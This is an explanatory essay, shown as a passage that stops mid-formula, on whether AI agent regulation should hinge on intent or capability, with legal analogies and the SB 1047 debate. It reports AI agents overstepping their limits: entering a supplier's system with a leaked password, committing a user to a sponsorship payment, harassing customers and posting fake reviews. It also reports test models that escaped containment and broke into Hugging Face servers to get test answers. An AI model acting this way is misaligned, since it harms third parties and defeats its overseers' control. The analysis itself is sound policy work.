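# Intent-based and capability-based triggers for controlling agentic AI

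## Two ways a legal duty can be triggered

Some laws that control artificial intelligence (AI) apply when a person does something wrongful with an AI system, or intends to. Others apply when a system can do something dangerous, or can act for long stretches without supervision, whatever its owner intends. Choosing between these triggers is hardest for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other computers.

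Suppose a furniture importer asks an agent to compile a table of its suppliers' delivery times. One supplier keeps its figures behind a login. The agent finds a working password that someone left in a public code repository, logs in, copies the figures and delivers the table. The task is lawful, and nobody at the importer told the agent to break in or thought it might. An employee who knowingly did the same would probably have committed a crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect agents to become steadily more capable of such acts. In 2026, agents did break into outside computer systems without being told to.

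The law here could be triggered by the unauthorised entry, by the importer's carelessness in giving the agent a free hand, or by the agent's ability to break into computers unsupervised. The agent already had that ability months earlier, before the importer had heard of the product. A regulator could have tested for it before the agent went on sale, whereas a trigger based on the break-in would apply only after the supplier had suffered it.

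### Trigger, duty and party

A *trigger* is the fact that must be present before a legal duty, ban or penalty applies. People easily confuse it with the duty and with the party who bears it. With a speed camera, the trigger is a car above the limit and the penalty is a fine. The party who pays may be the driver or the car's registered owner, depending on the jurisdiction. A legislature can change any one of these without changing the others.

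AI law has the same parts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes one trigger, the EU AI Act's presumption that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists duties for general-purpose models, which include registration with the European Commission and a long list of safety and security criteria. The company that provides the model owes these duties. Someone who thinks the list of criteria is too long is objecting to the duties and may still accept the trigger.

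An *intent-based trigger* depends on what a person intended or knew, or what they used a system for. A *capability-based trigger* depends on what a system can do, which a regulator may measure directly or estimate through a proxy such as training computation. An *autonomy trigger* is a capability-based trigger that depends on how far a system can plan and act without human supervision.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that risk depends on a model's capability, but also on how many malicious people want to use the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared. The paper still recommends capability as a useful measure for regulators because it is easier to evaluate than risk.

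### The ladder of mental states

Intent-based triggers are graded by the mental state they require, which lawyers call the *mens rea* of an offence. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code* (selections from UMKC School of Law). The Code is a template for legislatures (Open Casebook, *MPC culpability definitions*), and its drafters wanted four defined terms to replace vague old ones such as "maliciously". *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts twenty-five states with culpability provisions that show the Code's influence. Strict liability sits below the four terms, since the mental state does not matter there.

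| Mental state | What a court must find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The act or its result was the person's conscious object | A trader tells an agent to break into a rival's server |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the result was practically certain | A manager wants only the rival's price list, but knows the agent cannot get it without breaking in |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | An operator has watched the agent slip past two logins and sets it to work again without limits |
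| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | An operator never thinks about logins, though a reasonable operator would have |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the person's mind | An operator pays for the break-in however careful she was |

The most important division for AI is between recklessness and negligence. Proving purpose, knowledge or recklessness requires evidence of what someone actually had in mind. Negligence is judged by an *objective standard*, what a reasonable person would have noticed or done, so a court can find it without knowing what the defendant was thinking. Under the Code, a statute that names no mental state requires at least recklessness. The Code mostly limits strict liability, which it calls "absolute liability", to minor violations and to statutes outside the Code whose drafters plainly wanted it. Civil courts, which award compensation rather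 than prison sentences, use negligence and strict liability far more freely.

According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, most federal criminal statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly", which means with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Some regulatory offences require that the defendant acted "willfully", which also involves awareness that the conduct was unlawful.

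Under the Code, the required mental state also applies separately to each material element of an offence, including the conduct, the surrounding circumstances and the result. The importer acted with purpose in ordering the table, but that part was lawful. It neither intended nor knew about the unauthorised entry, and it wasn't reckless about it unless somebody there had noticed a risk and ignored it.

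### Model, system, agent, and the people around them

A capability-based trigger requires measuring what a model or system can do, but the law does not define these two terms consistently. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no clear, consistent line between them. It proposes defining a *model* as an architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers set during training, and a *system* as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

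*Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, describes a US federal bill, the AI AGENT Act, that defines AI agents as programs that use a model to plan, take actions and use tools on their own to complete a task. The bill contrasts them with programs that only answer a single prompt. In law, "agent" has an older meaning: a person who agrees to act for someone else and under that person's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn against confusing the two meanings. They argue that AI agents remain "fundamentally software", and that the law of human agents is useful mainly as a list of harms that engineers should design against.

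A Chinese court has already relied on the difference between a model and a system in a criminal case. Sun and colleagues recount the AlienChat dispute, in which the court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The application ran on an underlying model, but the court found the application's developers at fault because components they had added led the model to produce the material. The same distinction complicates drafting a capability-based trigger, because a model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to do much more once someone gives it a web browser and a store of passwords.

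The *developer* trains the model behind an agent, the *deployer* puts the agent into service in a product or an organisation, and the *user* gives it a task. Statutes do not always use these terms. The EU's AI Act calls the company that supplies a model or system the "provider" and uses "deployer" roughly to mean a professional user, so the importer would count as a deployer under the Act. Some American bills use "operator" for either the deployer or the user. Sometimes one company fills every role, as when an AI laboratory runs its own agent on an internal test.

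### The dual-use assumption

A technology is *dual-use* when it can bring large benefits and also serve harmful ends. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) traces the debate to nuclear and life-science research, long before language models. Legislatures and courts have usually reasoned that a person, not the tool, chooses between good and bad uses, so whoever chooses a bad use should answer for it. Under this reasoning, the maker is responsible only if they steered people towards the bad use.

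American copyright law follows this chain closely. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the cases. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the maker of the Betamax video recorder was not liable for customers who copied films illegally, because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses. In 2005 it held Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, liable for its users' copying because the company had taken active steps to encourage it. In March 2026 the Court overturned a billion-dollar jury verdict against Cox, an internet provider that had kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were downloading music illegally. It held that a provider that knows about infringement is liable only if it also induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. The Congressional Research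 Service expects the ruling to make similar suits against AI companies harder to win.

Those are civil cases, but prosecutors face a similar requirement when they charge the supplier of a service. Just Security compares two federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited advertisements for prostitution so that they would pass moderation, and coached the advertisers. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and juries convicted three more. FedEx kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite official warnings, but it treated those pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped the charges four days into the trial.

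Company procedures also assume that every consequential action starts with a human decision, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) observes. Firms appoint approvers, record who authorised what and assign each incident to an owner.

### Both triggers in older law

The law can sometimes intervene before anyone loses anything. A burglary charge generally requires an unlawful entry and an intent to commit a crime inside, but possession of burglar's tools is a separate offence that requires no entry. Under the New York statute (New York State Senate, *Possession of burglar's tools*), a person commits it by having a tool that is designed or commonly used for break-ins or theft, in circumstances that show an intent to use it that way. The police still have to show that intent, which can be difficult. *Evidence Did Not Support Conviction for Attempted Possession of Burglar's Tools* (New York Appellate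 Digest, 2015) reports the case of a man who carried tools on a bicycle and stopped in broad daylight to look into two or three cars. He never touched the tools, and an appeal court found the evidence too weak to support the conviction.

Fraud law punishes anyone who deceives others for gain, whether by letter or by telephone. The federal licensing rule for explosives is triggered by the material instead. *Unlawful acts*, in GovInfo's text, forbids anyone to import, make or deal in explosives as a business without a licence, so even a quarry supplier with blameless motives needs one. *Penalties*, also in GovInfo's text, sets a maximum sentence of ten years for breaking this rule. The same statute also has an intent-based trigger. As PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §842* summarises it, the statute bans teaching people to make explosives with the intent or knowledge that they will use the lesson for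 a violent federal crime. The maximum sentence for that offence is twenty years.

New York's law on forgery devices combines the two triggers in a single section. In Public.Law's text of *N.Y. Penal Law Section 170.40*, someone who has a plate or machine specifically designed for counterfeiting is guilty if he knows what it is. Someone who has a device that is only "capable of or adaptable to" forgery is guilty if he intends to use it for that, or to help another person do so. The prosecutor therefore has less to prove about the owner when the object is more specialised. A general-purpose AI agent looks much more like the adaptable device, which is a difficulty for a legislature that wants to regulate it without requiring proof of intent, as it regulates dynamite.

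Either kind of trigger can therefore apply before or after harm. An intent-based trigger can apply before harm, as with possession of burglar's tools, or after it, as with fraud. A capability-based trigger can require a licence in advance, or it can make a contractor who blasts rock pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however careful he was. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as hiring, can also apply at either point. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that many of these rules are in practice preemptive and require businesses to assess risks before anything has gone wrong.

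Some recent AI laws apply before harm occurs and others apply after. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses two California statutes. AB 316 applies after harm and bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading the system's autonomy as a complete defence. SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to manage risks under a safety framework before harm occurs, and to report critical incidents. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that a European product-liability directive due in December 2026 will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective AI software.

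### The step that fails

The importer's case is a counterexample to the dual-use claim that a person must have picked the harmful use. The importer picked a lawful end, and the software selected the means. Yao describes this as the human controlling the "what" and the agent the "how", and says that the path to harm may be "neither fully chosen by the user nor specifically foreseen by the developer".

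His leading example comes from a *New York Times* report of March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed on Heyneman's behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship, though he had authorised only the outreach. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

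*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that tells an agent to reduce customer cancellations. Although its instructions contain nothing harmful, the agent discovers that messages that make customers feel guilty work, and it escalates until it is harassing people.

The old reasoning still works for plain misuse. When a fraudster directs an agent to defraud pensioners, the user supplies the harmful objective, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, and the agent may be following its instructions perfectly. A court can expect to find a person who chose the bad use.

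When the system selected the means, the same search may end with the person closest to it. After an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats this as a sign that liability tends to fall on the closest person, however much control that person really had. The example is imperfect because the driver had been distracted by a streaming device and bore some blame herself, whereas the importer's staff, who were asleep or at lunch while the agent worked, may bear none.

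Rules that apply before harm can contain the same assumption. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to assess risks based on a product's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that neither idea fits a general agent. Its purpose is to do whatever the user needs, which is too broad to base a risk assessment on, and it can chain actions in sequences that no developer listed.

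How much of the law this upsets is disputed. Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that today's agents resemble traditional products more than people commonly assume. If he is right, the supplier in the example may be little worse off, because manufacturers have long been liable for defective brakes even when nobody intended the crash. A prosecutor has a harder case, because purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a person who was at least aware of the risk, and there may have been no such person at the importer.

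## The case for regulating uses and conduct

Most people who want the law to regulate what people do with AI had simpler cases in mind than the importer's, such as a fraudster using a chatbot. They made much of their argument in 2024, when they opposed California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to assess their models' safety and remain able to shut them down, and it could have made developers liable if somebody used a model to cause a catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting in the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024) that it applied regardless of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment.

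Several of the bill's best-known critics had a stake in the outcome. Matt Perault wrote for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and would gain from lighter rules. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the teaching company Coursera, manages an investment fund. Jeremy Howard runs a small research lab, Answer.AI, and writes free software for training models. Dean Ball attacked the bill in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He later led the writing of the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him. By the summer of 2026 he was a vice-president at OpenAI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

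### The tool and its user

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, gives the argument in its most general form. Spelled out with some help from Ng and Howard, it runs like this:

1. A general-purpose model can serve a vast number of purposes, and its developer cannot control which ones people choose.
2. Harm arises when somebody puts the model to a harmful use.
3. Existing law already forbids most harmful uses, and it makes no exception for AI.
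4. Lawmakers should therefore enforce the law on harmful uses, mend it where it has gaps, and leave the building of models alone.

Perault supports this by pointing to how the law has treated earlier technologies. If someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how factories make hammers. Congress put no burdens on TCP/IP, the protocol computers use to exchange data over the internet, but a website that broke the law was still liable. Fraud, civil-rights, antitrust and consumer-protection statutes apply to anyone who uses an AI model to break them. Where prosecutors struggle with such cases, Perault proposes training them and getting agencies to share information. He also accepts new laws if they address a risk for which there is evidence and do more good than harm.

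Ng compares AI to an electric motor. Writing in Time as the bill neared the governor's desk, he pointed out that the same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024), he argues that if the law held manufacturers liable anyway, they would close or make motors too small to be useful, which would prevent people from making blenders as well as bombs. In his earlier statement to the Senate (Ng), he asks legislators to start from the outcomes they want in each application, such as safe medical devices and underwriting software that doesn't discriminate.

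Ng also uses the motor analogy to make a stronger claim, that a model has no fixed level of risk for a regulator to measure, just as nobody can find out whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. He credits this idea to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Computing and Society's *How should AI be regulated?* summarises their essay "AI safety is not a model property". They argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop a determined abuser, who will find a way round the refusals, and hinders people with honest reasons for asking. A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents, arguing that whoever certified an agent before release would have to foresee every tool it might use, including tools that did not exist yet. It proposes continuous evaluation in real-world use.

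This shows that no test can prove a model safe in every setting, but a test might still show that a model is dangerous. If a model can find unknown flaws in common software and exploit them without help, that ability matters wherever someone connects the model to a network.

Howard moved some way towards a middle position in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), which recommended writing laws about systems instead of models. He then learned from the California legislature's privacy committee that the bill's definition of AI had been meant for systems and applied to models only because of a drafting error. But a rule about systems can still be triggered by what a system is able to do, so Howard's recommendation doesn't by itself settle whether the trigger should be intent or capability.

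Critics also question the comparison to a hammer. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus responds with the example of explosives, which are also dual-use but which nobody may make and sell freely. Hammers and dynamite both need a person to misuse them, but they differ in how much damage one person can do before anybody intervenes, and in how much harder the same damage would be without the tool. The a16z speakers in *How Should AI Be Regulated?* partly accept this reasoning, because they want policy to concentrate on harmful uses until people better understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks it adds to those that already exist. Evidence of a large added risk would therefore count against their position.

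### Copies and code

Another argument is that a model's safeguards are easy to remove. A model's weights, its trained parameters, are a file that anyone can copy once the developer publishes it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Ng notes that there is no known defence against someone who retrains an open model to remove its refusals, and that users can also trick closed models into dropping theirs. On this view, rules about models will constrain only the companies that obey them, so the law should concentrate on what people do with the copies.

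Bengio (2024), a pioneer of the field who supported SB 1047, draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He cites an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms forbade this, but the model was already public. For much more capable models, he argues, society must act before release. Tech Policy Press takes a middle position, arguing that a ban on open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else.

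Bengio's argument is the more convincing one when the first copy comes from an identifiable company, because that company can still test the model before publishing it. His argument is weaker when a developer outside the law's reach publishes a comparable model. A check before release would then only delay access, perhaps by just a few months, and whether the delay justifies the burden depends on what defenders can do in that time.

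In the United States, a law requiring a licence to publish model weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make speakers get official permission first. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. If weights are enough like source code, a licensing scheme for them would be hard to defend.

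The comparison is open to doubt, though. Programmers read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading billions of weights. Courts also distinguish between the ideas code expresses and what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but still upheld an order against posting it online. The argument is strongest against requiring a licence to publish, weaker against a duty to test a model or report an accident, and has almost no force against a rule on how a company contains a model it keeps to itself.

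### Who can afford the lawyers

Perault and Howard both argue that rules on development favour the largest companies. A big laboratory can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance, but a start-up cannot. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, Howard (2024) lists fees, audits and legal advice among the costs of compliance. He predicts that only big businesses will make general-purpose tools if the law holds the makers liable for misuse. Customers would then have fewer models to choose from, and outside researchers would have fewer open models to check for faults.

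SB 1047 partly addressed this by covering a newly trained model only if its training cost at least $100 million, which excluded nearly every start-up. Ball pointed out that the version he read set no such minimum for *fine-tunes* (existing models that somebody has trained further) and let a state agency lower the computing threshold for them at any time. Later amendments exempted work costing less than $10 million or $100 million, depending on the type of work, from some requirements. Ng acknowledged these exemptions in *Time* but still opposed the bill.

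He had a reason that the exemptions don't address. Many small developers never train a large model and instead build on one that a big company has published for free. If the big company stops publishing because it fears lawsuits over what strangers do with the weights, the small developer loses the model even though the law never applied to it. How many companies would stop is uncertain, and both a16z, which invests in many small companies, and the large laboratories that sell closed models have an interest in the answer. Ng accuses some of those laboratories of lobbying for rules that would hinder open competitors.

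Ball's main fear was political. In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* he imagines an agency that a legislature has set up to prevent AI catastrophes. No catastrophe comes, and the staff want to prove their worth. Meanwhile parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. The parents are using large models that the agency oversees, so it already has the safety paperwork. It can find fault with that paperwork, demand the company's internal records, or sue. Grateful legislators give it more staff and wider powers, and an agency created to stop bioweapons ends up with a say in who may use AI to teach.

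A reader commented under the essay that having no agency could be worse, because politicians would write new rules in the panic after a scandal, under the same pressure from interest groups. Ball's account is a forecast, and it applies at least as well to an agency that regulates uses, since teachers' unions would regularly lobby a regulator for AI in schools. Ball could accept that, because he doesn't favour regulating uses either.

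### Use rules and conduct rules

In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Ball distinguishes three approaches. Model-level regulation has the government oversee the most capable models. Use-based regulation sets rules for each application of AI, such as its use in classrooms, police departments or insurance companies. Conduct-based regulation applies the same laws against fraud, theft and other crimes whatever tools the criminal used, and the legislature updates those laws only where they are too burdensome or failed to anticipate a new crime. Ball prefers the third approach and complains that people often mistake it for the second.

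Ball's example is OpenAI's May 2024 demonstration of GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation and interpret video from a phone's camera. A researcher pointed the camera at his face and asked the model to guess his mood, which it did. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball asks whether ChatGPT had therefore become unlawful in European schools. A teacher may lawfully infer from a pupil's face that the pupil is bored, so Ball sees no obvious reason why software should not do the same.

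The ban is narrower than he suggests. It covers putting a system into service for that specific purpose, or using one that way, so a school doesn't obviously break the law by having a general assistant that could read faces if asked. Software also warrants different treatment from a teacher's glance, because a camera can watch every pupil all day and keep a record. His wider complaint is harder to answer. To regulate by use, a legislature has to list the uses of a technology whose uses aren't settled, and keep that list up to date.

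Samuel Hammond, the policy analyst whose theses on AI had provoked Ball's essay, replied in the comments that the European rule proved his point that use-based rules usually reach much further than rules aimed at a technology. He agreed that conduct-based rules would be better than use-based ones, but said they were still broader than a computing threshold that picks out a few large laboratories for oversight. A rule on AI in hiring applies to every employer who uses the software, including a firm with ten staff. This weakens the argument about small companies, because a rule on uses can cost them more than a rule on models they are too small to train.

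Rules on use and rules on conduct overlap in practice. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, as an example of regulating AI by use. HIPAA predates the widespread use of algorithms in medicine and protects patients' data whatever software a hospital runs, so in Ball's scheme it looks more like a rule on conduct.

Ball later changed his emphasis. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) that rules on models and rules on uses may both fail to address the most worrying risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. They recommended regulating the large companies that develop these models, as American law regulates banks and insurers.

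### Enforcement away from the model

In *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, published in the magazine IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, the engineer John deVadoss proposes sorting uses of AI into tiers by risk, so that a tool for drafting letters would carry lighter duties than one that helps to run a power station. App stores, cloud services, payment systems and insurers would enforce these duties, because AI products depend on them to reach customers and make money. An app store can remove a product, a cloud service can close an account, and an insurer can refuse cover until a hospital has tested its diagnostic software.

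This arrangement has an advantage over rules on weights, because a regulator doesn't need to know who holds a copy of a model if nobody can sell a harmful product built on it. It works less well against someone who isn't selling anything. A criminal who runs an open model on his own machines doesn't need an app store, and an agent that a laboratory is testing internally has no customers or payments.

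dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* makes room for an exception. Its starting point is drink-driving law, which gives the driver, the bar and the state different duties according to what each of them controls, and it would divide responsibility for AI in the same way. It would let the government block a model's release only if safeguards in products and rules on use could not prevent a serious danger in time. Whoever applied that test would have to begin by finding out what the model could do. Even a mostly use-based scheme may therefore need a capability-based trigger for its worst cases.

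### A fraud with and without an agent

Suppose a hotel owner asks a chatbot for fifty glowing reviews by guests who never stayed, and posts them. Regulating conduct works very well here, because the owner intended to deceive people, wrote the request and took the extra bookings, and investigators can trace the reviews to him. The law applies whether a chatbot or a person wrote them. The model's developer could hardly have prevented the fraud, since a real guest who wants help with a real review asks for much the same text. A capability-based trigger would be useless, because it would have to cover every model that can write a short positive review. Ng cites the Federal Trade Commission's action against fake reviews as an example of good regulation, and he is surely right about cases like this one.

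Suppose the owner tells an agent to raise the hotel's rating and goes on holiday. The agent finds out what affects ratings, opens fifty accounts and posts the same reviews. This deceives the guests just as before and is just as illegal. But as in the importer's case, no person chose the deception, and the comparisons with hammers and motors all rest on the premise that somebody did.

Conduct rules can still apply here to some extent. American consumer-protection law generally doesn't require proof that a business intended to deceive, so a regulator might still act against the hotel. A prosecutor charging the owner with fraud would have to show what he intended or knew, and he didn't intend to deceive anyone.

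### Answers after the Hugging Face break-in

A real case of the problem occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that the models escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, to obtain the solutions to the test.

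Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, mostly did not ask for new laws, even after a rogue AI model attacked his company. "I'm not even sure that we need to reinvent the wheel," he told Politico in a September interview quoted in *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (2026), from the conservative outlet Townhall. He thought the law on cyberattacks already worked well and mainly needed enforcing and adapting. He had gone a little further in August, when he called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. But he did not back a bill that would let the government throttle or shut down a model during a loss of control.

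His confidence in existing law may be misplaced. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the federal hacking statute covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without authorisation, which Weil describes as language written for humans. It also reports that OpenAI calls a suit under California's computer-access law "completely without merit".

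Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument more heatedly. In an interview quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, he said that there were already plenty of laws and that the authorities should apply them, mentioning both civil and criminal liability. Huang has a stake in the matter, since Nvidia supplies the laboratories with chips and now owns Hugging Face. Mother Jones' *Nvidia thinks it can stop rogue AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia launched a product for containing agents while he was calling AI oversight an "engineering problem", and argues that this amounts to letting the industry police itself.

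Huang also said that if laboratories could not contain their experiments at all, "we have to shut the labs down". That drastic rule would have a capability-based trigger, because it would depend on the models' ability to escape rather than on anyone's wrongdoing.

A better argument for conduct-based regulation comes from writers much less friendly to the industry. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling the agents "rogue". They want investigators to examine the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made, and they warn that an inquiry into the model's behaviour could end up building OpenAI's defence for it. On this view, there was human conduct to judge even though nobody chose the break-in, because somebody chose to run the test with weaker safeguards and somebody decided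 that the isolation was good enough.

This defence creates a problem for anyone who wants to regulate use and leave development alone. The models had no customers in that test, and Nguyen and colleagues want to examine decisions about how to develop and evaluate them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases. Calling an internal test a "use" would preserve the slogan, but regulators would then be supervising a laboratory's experiments, which is much of what those who coined the slogan wanted to prevent.

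A court would also need a standard for judging those decisions. Weil doubts that Hugging Face could easily prove negligence, because it would first have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training, testing and containing such a model, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Reasonable care surely depends on what the model can do. Few people would blame a company for weak containment of a system that can only summarise documents, but many would if the company knew that the system could bypass security controls.

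## The case for triggers based on capability and autonomy

A court judging whether OpenAI had taken enough care before the Hugging Face break-in would have to find out what the company's models had been able to do. Supporters of capability-based triggers want somebody to find that out before a company releases a model or, for the most dangerous abilities, during training.

### Harm that nobody can pay for

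A penalty after the fact compensates the victim and makes the next person more careful. It does both badly when the damage is more than the wrongdoer can pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so it would be worth spending almost that much to remove the risk. But the company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the expected cost to its owners is only $10 million, and fear of a lawsuit gives them no reason to spend more than that. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance would help if an insurer could cover a loss of that size.

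Money cannot remedy some harms. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues listed "an irreversible loss of human control" among the risks of more capable and autonomous AI. No court could reverse that loss or an engineered pandemic. The precautionary argument is that the law should act on credible evidence that such a large and irreversible harm could happen, without waiting for the first case.

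Stated that broadly, the argument would justify banning almost any technology, since people can imagine a catastrophe from most of them. Delaying a useful technology also leads to deaths, so the argument's supporters need some way to limit it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, offers one. OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it can measure it and can describe a plausible route from it to severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new in kind, scale or cost, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. This novelty requirement resembles a16z's idea of marginal risk, so the two camps may disagree less about the test than about which capabilities pass it.

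### One ability, several routes to harm

An AI system that can break into well-protected computers may cause harm because a criminal directs it, because a careless user lets it act without restrictions, or because it breaks in on its own initiative. Laws on intent and negligence may not cover a break-in that nobody chose, as in the importer's case. All these break-ins require the ability, so a safeguard triggered by the ability addresses them all. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) follows this reasoning for GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model. The company says its safeguards must stop malicious users and also contain the model if it takes unauthorised actions when no user is malicious.

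A dangerous ability alone doesn't cause harm. A model also needs access to a network and a reason to attack something on it, so a capability-based trigger will cover many systems that never hurt anyone. A legislature also can't simply forbid the dangerous abilities and keep the useful ones. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026), the capabilities that make AI valuable also make advanced systems harder to contain. Most proposals therefore use the trigger to impose safeguards and reserve outright bans for extreme cases.

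Aviation law is a better model for regulating agentic AI than Perault's hammer analogy. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that the Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aeroplane before it flies, and that other rules cover who may fly it and how to maintain it. The aeroplane needs its own approval because a good pilot does not make up for an unsafe design.

### Few makers, many users

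Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that many more people could afford to misuse such a model than to build one. It is therefore easier for a regulator to oversee the few companies that build these models than the millions of people who use them.

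Their paper gave the capability argument much of its present form. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so Ng's suspicion that large laboratories welcome rules that burden their rivals is relevant. The paper states, however, that contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it. It identifies three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, even after release, when users find better ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. Models also spread quickly. When Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted the weights on several websites within a week.

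The paper concludes from this that rules for particular sectors would miss some of the most serious risks, because the person who discovers that a general model can help design a pathogen may not work in any supervised sector. It leaves narrow systems, such as software built to search for toxic molecules, to other laws. This is partly because the developer's mental state makes liability much easier to establish in those cases, as it does for the owner of a counterfeiting plate in New York.

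In 2023 this was largely a forecast. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not appear to have capabilities that could severely threaten public safety. They also admitted that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

Later versions of the argument put more weight on what systems do on their own. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that "unchecked AI agency" threatens public safety. They add that long-term planning is an especially dangerous skill, because any plan for an AI to take control from humanity would probably be complex and take a long time.

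Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, makes a narrower case in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*. He would reserve new law for capabilities that let people do harm that was previously impossible or impractical, such as designing a bioweapon without much scientific training. Scheduling software, tutoring programs and other "boring AI" would stay under existing law. Frazier concedes much of what Perault and Ball want, but not the point about development, because he also favours mandatory security tests for autonomous systems.

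He also gives a reason to doubt that the list of builders will stay short. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, produced an advanced open model for less than leading American laboratories had spent. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) still found in June 2026 that the immense cost of frontier training kept it within a small number of companies. Both can be true, since the newest models may remain the work of a few laboratories while many others can afford to build models as capable as last year's. In that case, monitoring those few laboratories would give the rest of society a warning and perhaps a year to prepare.

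### Counting operations

A statute on dangerous models has to define them by a fact that both a company and a regulator can establish. Legislators have mostly chosen among training compute, development cost, measured capability and autonomy.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic a computer performs to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For the language models in common use, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

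C = 6 × N × D

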